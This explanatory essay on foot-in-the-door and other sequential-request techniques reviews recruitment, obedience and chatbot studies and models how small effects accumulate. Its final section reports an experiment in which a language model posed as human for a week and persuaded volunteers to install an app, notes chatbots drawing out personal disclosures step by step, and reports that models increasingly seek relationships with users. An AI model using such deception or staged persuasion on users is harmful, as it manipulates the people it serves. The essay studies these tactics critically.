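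*Communication engageante appliquée au tri sélectif* (Dupré, Meineri and Guéguen, 2014) compared one step with two in a study of household recycling. The study used "binding communication", which combines a persuasive message with an act that commits the person to the cause. One group received an ordinary foot-in-the-door procedure. The other two had a double version, one with weakly committing acts and the other with strongly committing ones.

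Six weeks later, all three procedures had changed how people said they sorted their waste. The change was greater when people had performed more than one act and when the act was more important. This fits the idea that a second step adds to the first, and the delay makes a passing mood an unlikely explanation. But the study stopped at two acts, so it can't show what further acts would add.

The measure is also weak, because someone who has done two things for recycling at a researcher's request may feel more pressure to report good habits than someone who has done one. The pressure may be greater if the acts were important. Weighing people's rubbish would have avoided this problem.

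It is also hard to separate the effect of the number of acts from the effect of their size. Only one group performed a single act, so the study could not compare a small single act with a large one. If one large act changes habits as much as two acts do, the size of the act matters and the series adds nothing. A charity that wanted to use this result would need to know whether to ask its supporters for two things or for one bigger thing.

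### Eight answers in a row

The French test of repeatedly saying "yes", published in 2013 by Nicolas Guéguen, Robert Joule and colleagues, seems to involve a much longer series. Without any earlier questions, 30 percent of people agreed to take the questionnaire home, compared with 60 percent after eight "no" answers and over 83 percent after eight "yes" answers.

The eight questions were about odd jobs in the home. Most men could say yes when asked whether they had ever assembled a storage unit, and no when asked whether they had installed a solar water heater. The men decided whether to answer before they knew which questions they would get, so about the same proportion should have refused in each group. Drop-out is therefore unlikely to explain the 23-point gap between the two groups. It could explain part of their advantage over the control group if their rates exclude men who refused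 the questions.

However, the men agreed to only one request, which was to answer some questions. Each "no" reported a fact about themselves and was not agreement to a further request. The researchers treated the result after eight "no" answers as an ordinary foot-in-the-door effect. At 30 percentage points, the effect is almost the same as the 31 points in Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment, where the first request was also to answer a few questions.

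It is unclear whether saying yes raised agreement. Dolinski points out that the experiment had no group that was asked questions without yes-or-no answers, such as how often they ate fruit or what time they went to bed. If 60 percent of such a group had taken the questionnaire, that would mean saying yes raised agreement. If 83 percent had taken it, that would mean saying yes added nothing and saying no lowered agreement. Saying no might have this effect because a man who has just admitted eight times that he has never done a particular job may be less willing to help.

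Dolinski suggests that repeating a word makes people more likely to give it as their next answer. The effect should then appear only when the target request follows immediately, and it should be gone by the next day. He calls for separate studies to test this. If he is right, a run of yeses could have a large effect in one conversation without carrying over to the next.

He also separates this effect from the "four walls" technique that door-to-door salesmen use, which works by getting answers that each take away a reason for refusing. A salesman might ask whether it is worth living healthily and whether the body needs vitamins, then offer a vitamin supplement. A customer who says yes to both questions and then refuses would seem to contradict herself. The salesman could also use questions that people answer no to, such as whether they should ignore the symptoms of a cold.

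Small steps could add up this way, but only until the customer ran out of reasons. The French experiment did not test this, because assembling a storage unit doesn't give people a reason to fill in a questionnaire about food.

Dolinski also wonders why the researchers reported only how many men agreed. They could have given each man a questionnaire and a stamped envelope, then counted how many questionnaires came back. Reviews of the door-in-the-face technique found weaker effects on what people did than on what they said they would do, so the effect here could also be weaker on what the men did.

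### Milgram's thirty steps

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited people for what he said was a study of learning and memory. Each participant, as the teacher, tested a learner, who was really Milgram's assistant, on pairs of words. For each mistake, the experimenter told the teacher to give the learner an electric shock 15 volts stronger than the last. The generator had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the participants believed they were real.

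*Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* describes the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, in which the teacher could not see the learner but heard recorded cries and protests. Smith (2017) reports in *New Milgram replication in Poland* that in one version, 26 of 40 people went on to the highest shock, two steps beyond a switch labelled "Danger: severe shock".

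In 1981, Gilbert proposed that participants in Milgram's obedience experiments went so far partly because the shocks rose so gradually. The first shock does little more than signal the learner's mistake, so almost nobody objects to it. The second is only slightly stronger, and someone who gave the first has no obvious reason to refuse it. The same is true of the third, and the experimenter never asks for anything very different from what the participant has just done.

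Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, call a series of rising requests a "multiple foot-in-the-door" and use it to help explain how ordinary Germans came to take part in Nazi crimes. They suggest that people who had painted a Star of David on a Jewish shop window were easier to persuade to throw a stone through it, and later to do worse. But the regime's power and propaganda were growing in the same years, and historians have no comparison group of similar people whom the regime asked for violence straight away. The account also leaves out people who refused an early step.

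The comparison with foot-in-the-door also has a weakness. Self-perception theory applies when people have little outside reason for what they do, but a scientist was standing over Milgram's participants and telling them to continue. In the experiment by Zuckerman and colleagues, a payment of $1.50 was enough to remove the effect of the first request. If the gradual rise in shocks increased obedience, it probably did so another way, for example by making each shock seem like the one before.

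### Where people stopped

Every step is 15 volts, so if people judge each shock only by how many volts it adds to the last, refusals should not cluster at any particular voltage. If they judge it by the percentage increase, the early steps should be the hardest, because the second shock is twice as strong as the first while the thirtieth is only 3 percent stronger than the twenty-ninth.

Grzyb and Doliński's experiment lets us check this because they report where each person stopped. For ethical reasons, they used only the first ten of Milgram's 30 steps. They paid 40 people in Poland the equivalent of about $12.50 in advance, told them they could leave at any time and keep the money, and gave each a 45-volt shock to show how the machine worked.

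| Button | Volts | Increase over the previous shock | People who had not yet refused | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | – | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 100% | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 50% | 40 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 33% | 40 | 1 |
| 5 | 75 | 25% | 39 | 0 |
| 6 | 90 | 20% | 39 | 0 |
| 7 | 105 | 17% | 39 | 1 |
| 8 | 120 | 14% | 38 | 3 |
| 9 | 135 | 13% | 35 | 0 |
| 10 | 150 | 11% | 35 | 0 |

Everyone accepted the two largest percentage increases in voltage, and four of the five refusals came after the increase had fallen below 20 percent. This counts against the idea that people judge each shock only by its percentage increase over the last one. By the seventh and eighth buttons the learner was crying out in pain, more loudly each time, so people may have been responding to his suffering or to the voltage itself.

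We can't conclude much about clustering from five refusals. If refusals were equally likely at every button, at least three of the five would still fall on the same button about one time in twelve.

Milgram's results suggest a clearer turning point at 150 volts. Most of Milgram's participants who went past that point continued to the end, which is why Jerry Burger stopped there in his milder 2009 version of the experiment, according to FORRT's teaching resource *Obedience to Authority*. In Burger's version, 150 volts is also the point where the learner demands to be let out.

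The pattern after 150 volts doesn't show that people were influenced by the shocks they had already given, because it would also appear without that influence. Suppose 20 people in 100 would stop if the learner asked to be released, and the other 80 would not stop for anything. All 80 would go on to 450 volts, because the people willing to stop had already left.

The learner's demand to be released also makes the next shock different in kind from the last, because he has withdrawn his consent. If people obey because they have no natural place to stop, his demand gives them one, and anyone who refuses then can give the withdrawn consent as the reason.

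### Looking ahead to the consequences

Gradual escalation might work by keeping people's attention on the next step instead of where the series leads. If so, it should work less well on people who have a reason to look ahead. Grzyb and Doliński mainly tested whether fear of revenge would make people disobey, but their results are also relevant here. They told half of the participants that the teacher and learner would later swap roles, so anyone who gave strong shocks could expect to receive them.

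Of the 20 people who expected to change places, 18 pressed all ten buttons, as did 17 of the 20 who did not expect to. Grzyb and Doliński also describe an unpublished dissertation by Constanzo, which had found much the same with 96 students and a somewhat different procedure. Of the 48 students who faced possible revenge, 7 refused to continue, compared with 11 of the 48 who did not face it.

Neither experiment gives any sign that the threat made people stop sooner. The Polish one is too small to rule out a sizeable effect, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 percentage points less obedience to 25 points more. People could also see all 30 switches and their labels from the start, unlike someone who agrees to one favour after another without knowing what comes next. They may have looked ahead and obeyed anyway because they found it hard to defy the experimenter.

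### The same steps with less obedience

Milgram used the same scale of shocks in many versions of his experiment. In one version, participants chose for themselves how strong a shock to give, and Grzyb and Doliński report that only 2.5 percent of them used every shock on the scale. Small steps are therefore not enough to get most people to the strongest shock when nobody tells them to increase it.

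A participant who chose the shock level himself could stay at 15 volts throughout, so he had no series of rising requests to refuse. This result therefore doesn't show that the gradual increases made no difference when someone else ordered them.

Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6 percent went to 450 volts. They found eight factors that affected obedience, including how directive and legitimate the experimenter was, how far away he was, how close the learner was, and whether other people urged the participant to disobey. The gradual increase in shocks was the same in all of these conditions, so it can't explain why some produced more obedience than others, but it could still have been necessary for obedience in every one.

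*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) discusses several other explanations, including the surprise of being given such a role and the social norm against openly defying authority. It cites an analysis by Künstler (2024) of how hard it was to stop in different versions of the experiment. An average of 11 percent of people went to the end in versions where they could stop without a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with 55 percent where stopping meant a clash.

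These conditions also differed in other ways, so fear of a clash may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is large, which suggests that a long series of small steps has much less effect on people who can leave quietly.

The 2025 experiment also varied the participant's role while keeping the same ten steps. Some participants taught the learner the material before testing him, which the researchers expected would make them feel more responsible for his mistakes. Of the 40 who taught him first, 31 reached 150 volts, compared with 36 of the 40 who only tested him. The difference of 12.5 percentage points was not significant (confidence interval about −3 to 28).

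The researchers also counted how often the experimenter had to urge people to continue, and this did differ significantly, with a median of 0.5 prompts among those who had taught the learner and 0 among the others. Counting only how many people finish a series misses the difference between someone who goes along without hesitation and someone who objects at every step. Recording hesitation could show whether later steps get easier, as compounding would predict, or whether people grow more reluctant but continue anyway.

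The wording of the prompts also mattered. Milgram's experimenter used four, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". The first three usually worked, while the fourth always led to refusal. The 2025 paper argues that the fourth broke the experimenter's promise at the start that people could leave. It may also have provoked reactance, which is resistance to a perceived threat to one's freedom. People who had already agreed to many small steps still refused once the pressure became explicit.

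### One severe shock or a rising series

To test Gilbert's explanation directly, an experimenter has to randomly assign people either to work up to a severe shock gradually or to start with that same shock. If gradation matters, more people in the gradual group should give the severe shock.

In 2016, Doliński and Grzyb compared one severe shock with a graded series, but the result did not establish Gilbert's explanation. A year later, they cited that experiment when they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the explanation empirically. *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (Grzyb and Doliński, 2020) reported two more studies of the hypothesis, and the 2025 paper still presents it as one of several competing accounts of obedience.

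Even with random assignment, this kind of comparison is hard to interpret, because by the tenth button someone in the graded series has heard the learner react to nine shocks, while someone who starts at 150 volts has heard nothing. If the small steps raised obedience by 15 percentage points and the learner's reactions lowered it by 15, the two groups would obey equally often and gradation would seem to have no effect.

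Researchers could deal with this by adding a group that gives nine shocks of 15 volts and then one of 150, with the same cries as the graded group. Both groups would have the same contact with the experimenter and obey the same number of instructions, so a difference between them would come from the rising steps. But loud cries after a mild shock might make people suspicious, and matching the cries to the voltage would bring back the original problem.

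Another difficulty is that nearly everyone obeys up to 150 volts. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reported a Polish replication in which 90 percent of the 80 participants pressed the last of ten buttons. That button represented 150 volts, a third of the maximum on Milgram's scale, although the headline of Smith's article calls it the "highest shock".

If 90 percent of people give the final shock after a graded series and 80 percent give it when asked for it at once, an experiment needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Groups in the 2025 experiment usually had 40 people. With groups that size and 90 percent obedience after the graded series, the difference would be significant only if obedience among people asked for the final shock at once fell to 70 percent or lower.

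Stopping at 150 volts also leaves out most of what Gilbert wanted to explain. If most people would give 150 volts when first asked, small steps can't raise compliance much at that level. They might raise it far more at 450 volts, which few people may be willing to give without giving smaller shocks first. Finding no difference after ten steps would therefore not rule out a large difference after thirty.

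The effects of gradual steps and authority may also depend on each other. Participants might refuse if an experimenter asked for 450 volts straight away, but when Milgram's experimenter let participants choose the level, almost none chose the highest one. Researchers would need four groups to test this, combining a gradual or abrupt route to 450 volts with strong or weak pressure to obey. If gradual steps increase obedience only under strong pressure, the gradual and abrupt groups should differ more when the pressure is strong.

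Researchers can't ethically run that experiment up to 450 volts, but they could use a harmless request such as unpaid work. They might ask one group for 10 minutes, then 20, and so on up to three hours, and ask another group only for the three hours. They could ask a third group for 10 minutes repeatedly before making the same final request. Few people would give a stranger three hours when first asked, so agreement would have plenty of room to rise in the gradual group.

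## How would small effects add up over many requests?

Few experiments have tested long series of ordinary requests, but we can work out what such a series would do under stated assumptions. The two models below use invented values for illustration. One shows how many people a requester would lose along the way, and the other shows how far the rest would move.

### Losing people along the way

Suppose a series has n steps, the last of which is the target request, and a refusal ends the series. If everyone still in the series accepts each step with probability a, the share of people who accept every step is aⁿ. At 90 percent acceptance per step, 35 percent of people complete ten steps, and at 95 percent, 36 percent complete twenty.

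A series of requests is worthwhile only if it leads more people to accept the target request than asking directly would. In Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment, 22 percent of people accepted when asked directly. To exceed that, a ten-step series needs more than about 86 percent of those asked at each step to accept, and a twenty-step series needs more than about 93 percent.

Doubling the number of steps therefore helps only if it cuts refusals at each step by about half, from 14 to 7 percent. People probably refuse smaller requests less often, but some reasons for refusing have little to do with the size of the request. A woman who is busy or tired of requests may turn down even a tiny one, and every extra step gives her another chance to do so.

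In the donation study by Wang and colleagues, 26 percent of people gave $2 when asked directly. A fundraiser who started at 50 cents and raised the sum by a third five times, to about $2, would need six agreements from each donor. To do better than the direct request, she would need more than 80 percent of the remaining people to agree each time. Rates that high are possible, at least under pressure. In Grzyb and Doliński's obedience experiment, 35 of 40 people completed ten steps, an average of nearly 99 percent per step.

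The model underestimates how many people complete all the steps because it treats everyone as alike. Suppose half of people accept every request and the other half accept each one with a probability of 0.8. The average acceptance rate at the first step is still 90 percent, but 55 percent of people complete ten steps instead of 35 percent. The acceptance rate among those remaining also rises, from 90 percent at the first step to 98 percent at the tenth, even though nobody has become more willing. It rises because the people who sometimes refuse drop out. A company that tracked how often its customers accepted offers could see the same rise and mistake it for growing influence.

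A requester who can ask again also loses fewer people. If everyone who refuses a step is asked once more and accepts with the same 90 percent probability, 99 percent pass each step and 90 percent complete all ten, compared with 35 percent if the requester asks only once at each step. The estimate with second requests is too high, since someone who has just refused will probably refuse again.

Some requesters gain from every step, as a shop does when each step is a purchase. In the original ten-step model, only 35 percent of people finish, but people accept nearly six steps on average.

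### How long the effect of each step lasts

In the drop-out model, accepting one step has no effect on a person's willingness to accept the next. In the second model, everyone accepts every step, and each acceptance makes them more likely to agree to the target request afterwards.

Adding percentage points at each step would soon give impossible totals, since twenty increases of 5 points would take agreement from 22 to 122 percent. Statisticians avoid this by adding to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A 22 percent chance means odds of 22 to 78, or 0.28, and log-odds of −1.27. A 50 percent chance has log-odds of 0, and a 78 percent chance has log-odds of +1.27. However much we add to the log-odds, the probability stays below 100 percent. The same addition changes the percentage a lot near 50 percent and very little near 0 or 100.

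If each acceptance adds b = 0.2 to the log-odds of agreeing to the target request, one acceptance raises agreement from 22 to 26 percent. This is small compared with the average foot-in-the-door effect, a rise from 22 to about 38 percent, which corresponds to a b of nearly 0.8.

Suppose also that a share d of the accumulated effect survives from one step to the next. Just after the last acceptance, that step contributes b, the one before contributes bd, the one before that bd², and so on. The total is

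b + bd + bd² + … + bdⁿ⁻¹ = b(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If the effects don't fade, d is 1 and the total is nb. Twenty steps then add 4 to the log-odds and raise agreement from 22 to 94 percent. If d is 0.8, twenty steps add only about 1, and agreement reaches 43 percent.

The table gives the percentage who agree to the target request for several values of d, always with b = 0.2 and a starting point of 22 percent.

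| Share surviving to the next step (d) | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps | Unlimited steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 36 | 43 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 26 | 39 | 62 | 68 |
| 0.95 | 26 | 41 | 79 | 94 |
| 1 | 26 | 43 | 94 | 100 |

Every row is the same after one step, so a two-request experiment can estimate b very precisely without showing whether twenty requests would bring agreement to 26 percent or 94 percent.

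When d is below 1, the total can never exceed b / (1 − d), which is 5 times the effect of one step if d is 0.8, 10 times if it is 0.9, and 20 times if it is 0.95. Small differences in d therefore change this limit a lot when d is close to 1. With a d of 0.8, an effect takes about three steps to lose half its strength, yet steps after the tenth add almost nothing to the total.

Five steps would be too few to measure d with a sample of ordinary size. The two values of d predict 36 and 43 percent at that point, and a researcher would need roughly 600 people in each group to tell them apart. After twenty steps, the predictions are 43 and 94 percent, and 20 people in each group would be plenty if nobody dropped out.

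### What an experiment with a delay can't tell us

The meta-analyses of the 1980s found that the delay between two requests made little difference to the foot-in-the-door effect. This would put d close to 1, even when steps are days apart, if later requests in a series did not weaken the effect of earlier ones. But they may, and experiments with a delay can't show whether they do, because the researcher makes no other requests in between. If a woman recalls only the last favour she did, as she might in Dolinski's account, each new favour replaces the one before. Then d is 0, even if she would have remembered a single favour for weeks.

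Everyday life also suggests that d can't be close to 1 for requests in general. With a b of 0.2 and no fading, thirty agreements would raise someone's chance of agreeing from 22 to 99 percent. If people hear dozens of requests a day, as Dolinski says, many people must agree to thirty small ones in a week, yet they still turn down large ones. Either the effects fade, or refusals cancel them, or they apply only to similar requests or to the same requester. This argument is weakest for a single person or company that asks for related things over a long period, because carry-over confined to one requester would be hard to notice.

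If effects fade with time, agreement depends on how often the requests come. Suppose 90 percent of the effect survives each day. Over an unlimited series, agreement would approach 68 percent with daily requests (d = 0.9) but only 29 percent with weekly ones (d = 0.48). The model leaves out reactance, though, and Chartrand's experiment suggests that a requester who hurries may provoke it.

The model also assumes that the twentieth acceptance adds as much as the first, which self-perception theory gives us reason to doubt. Suppose the effect doesn't fade, but each step adds only half as much as the one before. Agreement then levels off at 30 percent, just as it does when every step adds the same amount and half the effect disappears each time. A researcher who made the target request right after the last step couldn't tell these two cases apart. If she waited a few weeks, the effect would have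 shrunk only in the case where it fades.

Drop-out makes a long series look even less effective. If a requester loses 5 percent of the remaining people at each of twenty steps, 36 percent are left to hear the target request. With no fading, 94 percent of them agree, or 34 percent of everyone who started. With a d of 0.8, 15 percent of the original group agree, compared with the 22 percent who would have agreed if asked directly. The series gets more agreement than the direct request only if d is about 0.9 or higher. This calculation probably underestimates the series, because it assumes that people who leave would have been as likely to accept the target request as those who stay.

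### The argument from baseball

Psychologists have argued for forty years about whether small effects matter because they accumulate. The argument began when *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (Abelson, 1985) calculated how much of the variation in whether a major-league batter gets a hit comes from differences in skill. Batting averages, the share of attempts that produce a hit, centre on about .270, with a standard deviation of .025. The variance in the result of a single attempt is .27 × .73, or .197. Differences in skill contribute a variance of .025², about a third of one percent of that total. Abelson asked psychologists and graduate students at Yale to guess the figure, and the median of their 61 guesses was 25 percent.

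Skill matters to a team because each batter has hundreds of attempts in a season, and luck tends to average out over them. If luck on each attempt is independent, Abelson's figures imply that skill explains about 64 percent of the variation in players' averages over 550 attempts.

Small advantages can add up without compounding. A good batter has the same small advantage at every attempt, so he gets more hits over 500 attempts, even though the earlier attempts don't make the later ones more likely to succeed. Similarly, if a technique raises agreement from 22 to 26 percent on each of 100 separate requests, the requester gets about 26 agreements instead of 22, but the people he asked are no more compliant at the end than they were at the start.

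Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, applied Abelson's reasoning to psychology in general. They hold that an effect of r = .05 is very small for a single event but may have real consequences in what they call the "not-very long run". Their example is an agreeable student who has just moved into a dormitory. They assume that agreeableness correlates at .05 with the success of each social encounter and that she has 20 encounters a day, which add up to 550 in 27.5 days. They argue that by then agreeableness should have affected her popularity as noticeably as skill affects a batter's season.

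Another of their examples shows more clearly that consequences can build up even when the influence does not. A woman with an exhausting job comes home each evening slightly more likely to lose her temper with her spouse. She recovers completely overnight, so d is 0 in the model. Two years of slightly more frequent quarrels could still damage the marriage.

Funder and Ozer accept that effects don't always accumulate. People get used to a repeated stimulus, and their responses can level off or reverse, although some advantages grow faster as they build up. They also stress that the original estimate has to be reliable. Multiplying a small effect by hundreds of occasions also multiplies the error in the estimate, and a study needs about 1,500 people to rule out zero with an observed correlation of .05.

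Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) argued in *Small Effects* that psychologists should expect most individual effects to be small, because complex behaviour probably has a great many causes. They added that some small effects have serious consequences, especially when they accumulate over time or apply to many people.

A small effect can add up across many people without building up in any one person. Funder and Ozer imagine a political consultant choosing between two television advertisements. The correlation between which advertisement viewers see and whether it persuades them is small (r = .05). If 30 million people watch and opinion is about evenly split, the better advertisement persuades roughly 1.5 million more of them. That could decide an election, but it gives no reason to think that any one viewer would be persuaded further by seeing the advertisement twenty times.

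### The demand for evidence

Critics of this reasoning object when researchers assume that small effects accumulate, though they don't deny that it can happen. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues looked at 48 works that had cited Götz and colleagues by February 2022. Thirty-one used the citation to justify the importance of some effect, and none of the articles considered any argument that the effect might be unimportant.

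Anvari and colleagues want anyone who claims that an effect will accumulate to explain what would amplify it, what would counteract it, and why the amplification would be stronger. Self-fulfilling prophecies show why they need to consider both amplification and counteraction. When one person holds a negative stereotype of another, the target may start to behave in ways that confirm it. Laboratory studies usually involve only one person who holds the stereotype, so the effect could be larger in ordinary life, where the target meets many such people. But people also want others to see them as they see themselves, and they sometimes go out of their way to prove a stereotype wrong. Someone who considered only the number of encounters might miss this resistance.

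In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) object to one of the opposing side's main examples, the research on the Implicit Association Test cited by Götz and colleagues. The test measures how quickly people link social groups with good or bad words. Some researchers claim that the small biases it detects accumulate into large harms. Primbs and colleagues reply that these researchers have not shown that the biases accumulate or specified how they would.

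Abelson's mathematics has also been criticized. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026) argues that his assumptions are so restrictive that psychological research is unlikely to meet them, and that even small departures from them can greatly change the long-term effect.

In the baseball example, suppose just one percent of the variation that skill does not explain comes from something that lasts all season, such as an injury, and so doesn't average out. Skill would then explain about 21 percent of the variation in season averages, compared with 64 percent under Abelson's assumptions. A factor can even explain less in the long run than on a single occasion if it is less stable from one occasion to the next than the other influences on the outcome. The 2026 paper likewise finds that effects can shrink over time without any habituation, the weakening of a response to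 a repeated stimulus.

For sequential requests, the critics have the stronger argument. The strongest examples of accumulation involve something stable, such as skill or personality, that affects every occasion in the same direction. A requester's influence has to last through the person's other experiences between requests, and the requests themselves can provoke resistance. *Boundary conditions for the practical importance of small effects in long runs* agrees with Funder and Ozer that small effects can matter but cautions that extrapolation has limits, and going from two requests to twenty is a large extrapolation.

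### Curves that researchers have measured

A dose-response curve shows how an effect changes as the dose increases. Here the dose would be the number of earlier requests, but the available curves are for related kinds of influence.

Anvari and colleagues describe a street experiment that Milgram and colleagues published in 1969. Groups of the researchers' assistants looked up into an empty sky, and the researchers recorded how many passers-by looked up too. Larger groups had more influence at first, but increasing the group from five people to as many as fifteen made little further difference. This is a reason not to assume that influence keeps growing at its initial rate. However, the experiment varied how many people looked up at once, and the effects of repeated requests from one person may add up differently.

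The reanalysis cited in the LessWrong essay found that liking rises and then falls with repeated exposure. Anvari and colleagues also note that a reward becomes less effective the more often someone receives it. If people keep agreeing because they enjoy the thanks or the satisfaction of having helped, that reward may be worth much less by the twentieth favour than it was at the first.

All three findings suggest that effects weaken or level off, which in the model would mean a d well below 1 or steps that add less and less. But no row of the table matches the fall in liking after 10 to 20 presentations, because in the model another step never reduces agreement.

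A long series of requests could leave agreement lower than asking directly if irritation grew with each request. Suppose every acceptance adds 0.2 to the log-odds and this effect never fades, but each step also subtracts 0.02 times the step number because the person is getting annoyed. The first step then adds a net 0.18, the tenth adds nothing, and the twentieth subtracts 0.2. Agreement to the target request rises from 22 percent when asked directly to a peak of 41 percent around the tenth step, then falls to 19 percent by the twentieth. After five steps it is 36 percent, the same as in the table row where d is 0.8, but in that row agreement keeps rising to 43 percent.

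## What happens when the requester is an AI system?

Researchers tested sequential requests through computers long before computers could hold a conversation. Most of the early experiments made two requests within a few minutes. Since 2025, researchers have also followed people as they used language models, the systems behind AI assistants, for days or weeks. That is long enough for small influences to build up, but most of these studies measured trust, attachment or judgement rather than whether people agreed to requests.

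### Two requests in one encounter

The caller in Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment might have sounded warmer to one group than to another, which can't happen on a website. Gueguen and Jacob (2001) avoided this problem in *Fund-Raising on the Web* by inviting 1,008 people from e-mail lists to a site that raised money for a humanitarian organisation. Some visitors saw a petition before the donation request, and others went straight to the request.

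Other researchers worked in virtual worlds, where people move about as figures called avatars, whose appearance they choose. *To Be or Not Be Human-Like in Virtual World* (2020) describes an experiment that Eastwick and Gardner published in 2009. A researcher using an avatar asked to take players' pictures for a photo scavenger hunt, then asked them to teleport to a virtual Rio for another picture. Players who had agreed to the first picture accepted the trip more often than players who were asked only to take the trip. This was true whether the avatar had black or white skin.

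For the 2020 study, a French team used the same requests in the virtual world Second Life, but varied whether the avatar looked human.

| Researcher's avatar | Went to Rio when asked directly | Went to Rio after agreeing to the first picture |
|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 26 of 80 (33%) | 57 of 80 (71%) |
| Flower, balloon or cube | 43 of 120 (36%) | 47 of 120 (39%) |

A person controlled the avatar throughout, so neither experiment tested an AI system. They still suggest that the technique may depend on what the requester seems to be.

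Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, tested the technique with a chatbot as the requester. Participants played bank customers and asked the chatbot whether they could use their debit card in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked some of them to rate the conversation from one to five stars. It then asked everyone to fill in a 5-to-7-minute questionnaire.

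Half the participants talked to a chatbot with a human-like manner. It introduced itself as Alex, wrote in the first person, asked how they were and reacted to the answer.

| Chatbot | Agreed when asked directly | Agreed after giving a star rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 77% |
| Human-like | 84% | 95% |

With the plain chatbot, the star rating raised agreement from 63 to 77 percent, a ratio of 1.2. Adam and colleagues write that the rating made people more than twice as likely to agree, but this treats an odds ratio of 2.5 as a ratio of percentages. The effect of the rating was barely statistically significant, with a p-value of about .05. The conversation ended as soon as people answered, so the experiment measured only whether they said yes.

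This chatbot was much simpler than today's assistants. It ran on IBM's Watson service, which interpreted each typed message and then chose a reply. The chatbot made its requests at the end of a routine enquiry, and people had no reason to talk to it again.

Robots have also produced a foot-in-the-door effect in conversation. The door-in-the-face technique may transfer less easily, because it relies on people refusing an extreme first request, and in one attempt surprisingly many people accepted the robot's.

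Adam and Benlian, in *From web forms to chatbots*, note that websites increasingly replace forms with chatbots to get people to disclose more about themselves. A form shows all its questions at once, but a chatbot can ask them one at a time, which turns a single request into a series. Someone who would close a form with fifteen boxes might start answering a chatbot's questions and have disclosed most of the same information before losing patience.

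### Counting the people who refused

The experiments in virtual worlds and with the bank's chatbot left out everyone who refused the first request, which favours the technique.

In Second Life, 287 players heard the first request, for a picture, and 87 refused. Of the 200 who accepted, 104 (52 percent) went to Rio, but that is only 36 percent of everyone who heard the first request. When the avatar asked for the trip directly, 34.5 percent went. If none of the players who refused the picture would have accepted the trip, asking for the picture first made almost no difference to the number of trips.

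The advantage of the human-like avatars might remain after this correction. Suppose about 30 percent of players refused the picture regardless of how the avatar looked. Roughly half of all players whom a human-like avatar asked for a picture then went on to Rio, about 17 percentage points more than when it asked for the trip directly. On the same assumption, about 27 percent went when the flower, balloon or cube asked for a picture first, 9 points fewer than with a direct request. If the human-like avatars received most of the refusals, their advantage would be smaller.

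Adam and colleagues excluded 22 people who would not give a star rating. If those people are counted and the four groups were of similar size, about two thirds of the people the chatbot asked for a rating agreed to the questionnaire, compared with nearly three quarters of those it asked directly. A bank that wanted more completed questionnaires might therefore have done just as well, or better, without asking for the star rating.

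They also removed 97 people who failed at least one of two checks on what had happened in the conversation. One check was whether the chatbot had asked for feedback twice. In Dolinski's account, a small favour influences people only if they remember it when the larger request arrives, so the star rating should have had no effect on people who had forgotten it. Leaving them out would make the technique look stronger than it is among ordinary customers, who may not pay much attention.

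### Does it help to seem human?

The Second Life team suggests that a cube-shaped avatar gives people little sense of dealing with another person, so the social processes behind the technique may never start. This is hard to reconcile with self-perception theory, because a player who agrees to have her picture taken can conclude that she is helpful whether a human-shaped avatar or a cube asked her. It fits better with the idea that people feel committed to the requester, as some of the low-ball experiments suggest.

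Adam and colleagues concluded instead that the technique works through people's wish to be consistent and doesn't depend on the requester's social presence. They had asked participants how much human contact they felt, and those who felt more did not respond more strongly to the star rating.

Their data can't settle the question, because the groups averaged fewer than 40 people and the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The answer also depends on the measure. The star rating raised agreement by 14 percentage points with the plain chatbot and by 11 with the human-like one, but it multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2 with the plain chatbot and by about 3.6 with the human-like one. With the human-like chatbot, 84 percent of people agreed even without the star rating, which left little room for a gain in percentage points.

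The chatbot's human-like manner had a larger effect than the star rating. Among people who heard only the target request, 84 percent agreed to it when the human-like chatbot asked and 63 percent when the plain one did. However, the human-like chatbot also asked people how they were and whether they had used a chatbot before. Answering easy questions is the kind of small favour that Freedman and Fraser used, so part of the human-like manner's effect may have been a foot-in-the-door effect. An experimenter could check this by having the plain chatbot ask two impersonal questions of the same length.

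Current assistants already have a human-like manner. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025. It used another model to score each one for relationship-seeking behavior toward the user, such as joking, showing emotion or claiming to have experiences of its own. The scores rose by nearly one point a year on a 1-to-10 scale.

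### A request after a week of messages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment based on romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend someone online and later persuade them to put money into a fake investment. Each volunteer texted with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was human, and the other was a language model that pretended to be human by delaying its replies and making small typing mistakes. Both followed a plan adapted from scammers' instructions, which called for attention and emotional support.

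On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, 46 percent installed it for the AI partner and 18 percent for the human partner.

Those percentages amount to 10 people who installed the AI partner's app and 4 who installed the human partner's. The researchers describe the difference as significant, but every volunteer heard both requests, so the right test depends on how many people said yes to both. An exact test for paired answers gives a p-value below .05 only if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI partner's. If even one of them did not, the p-value is .07 or higher.

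The requests also differed. The AI partner recommended a productivity app and the human partner recommended a puzzle app, and each gave a different pretext. Some volunteers may simply have had more use for the productivity app.

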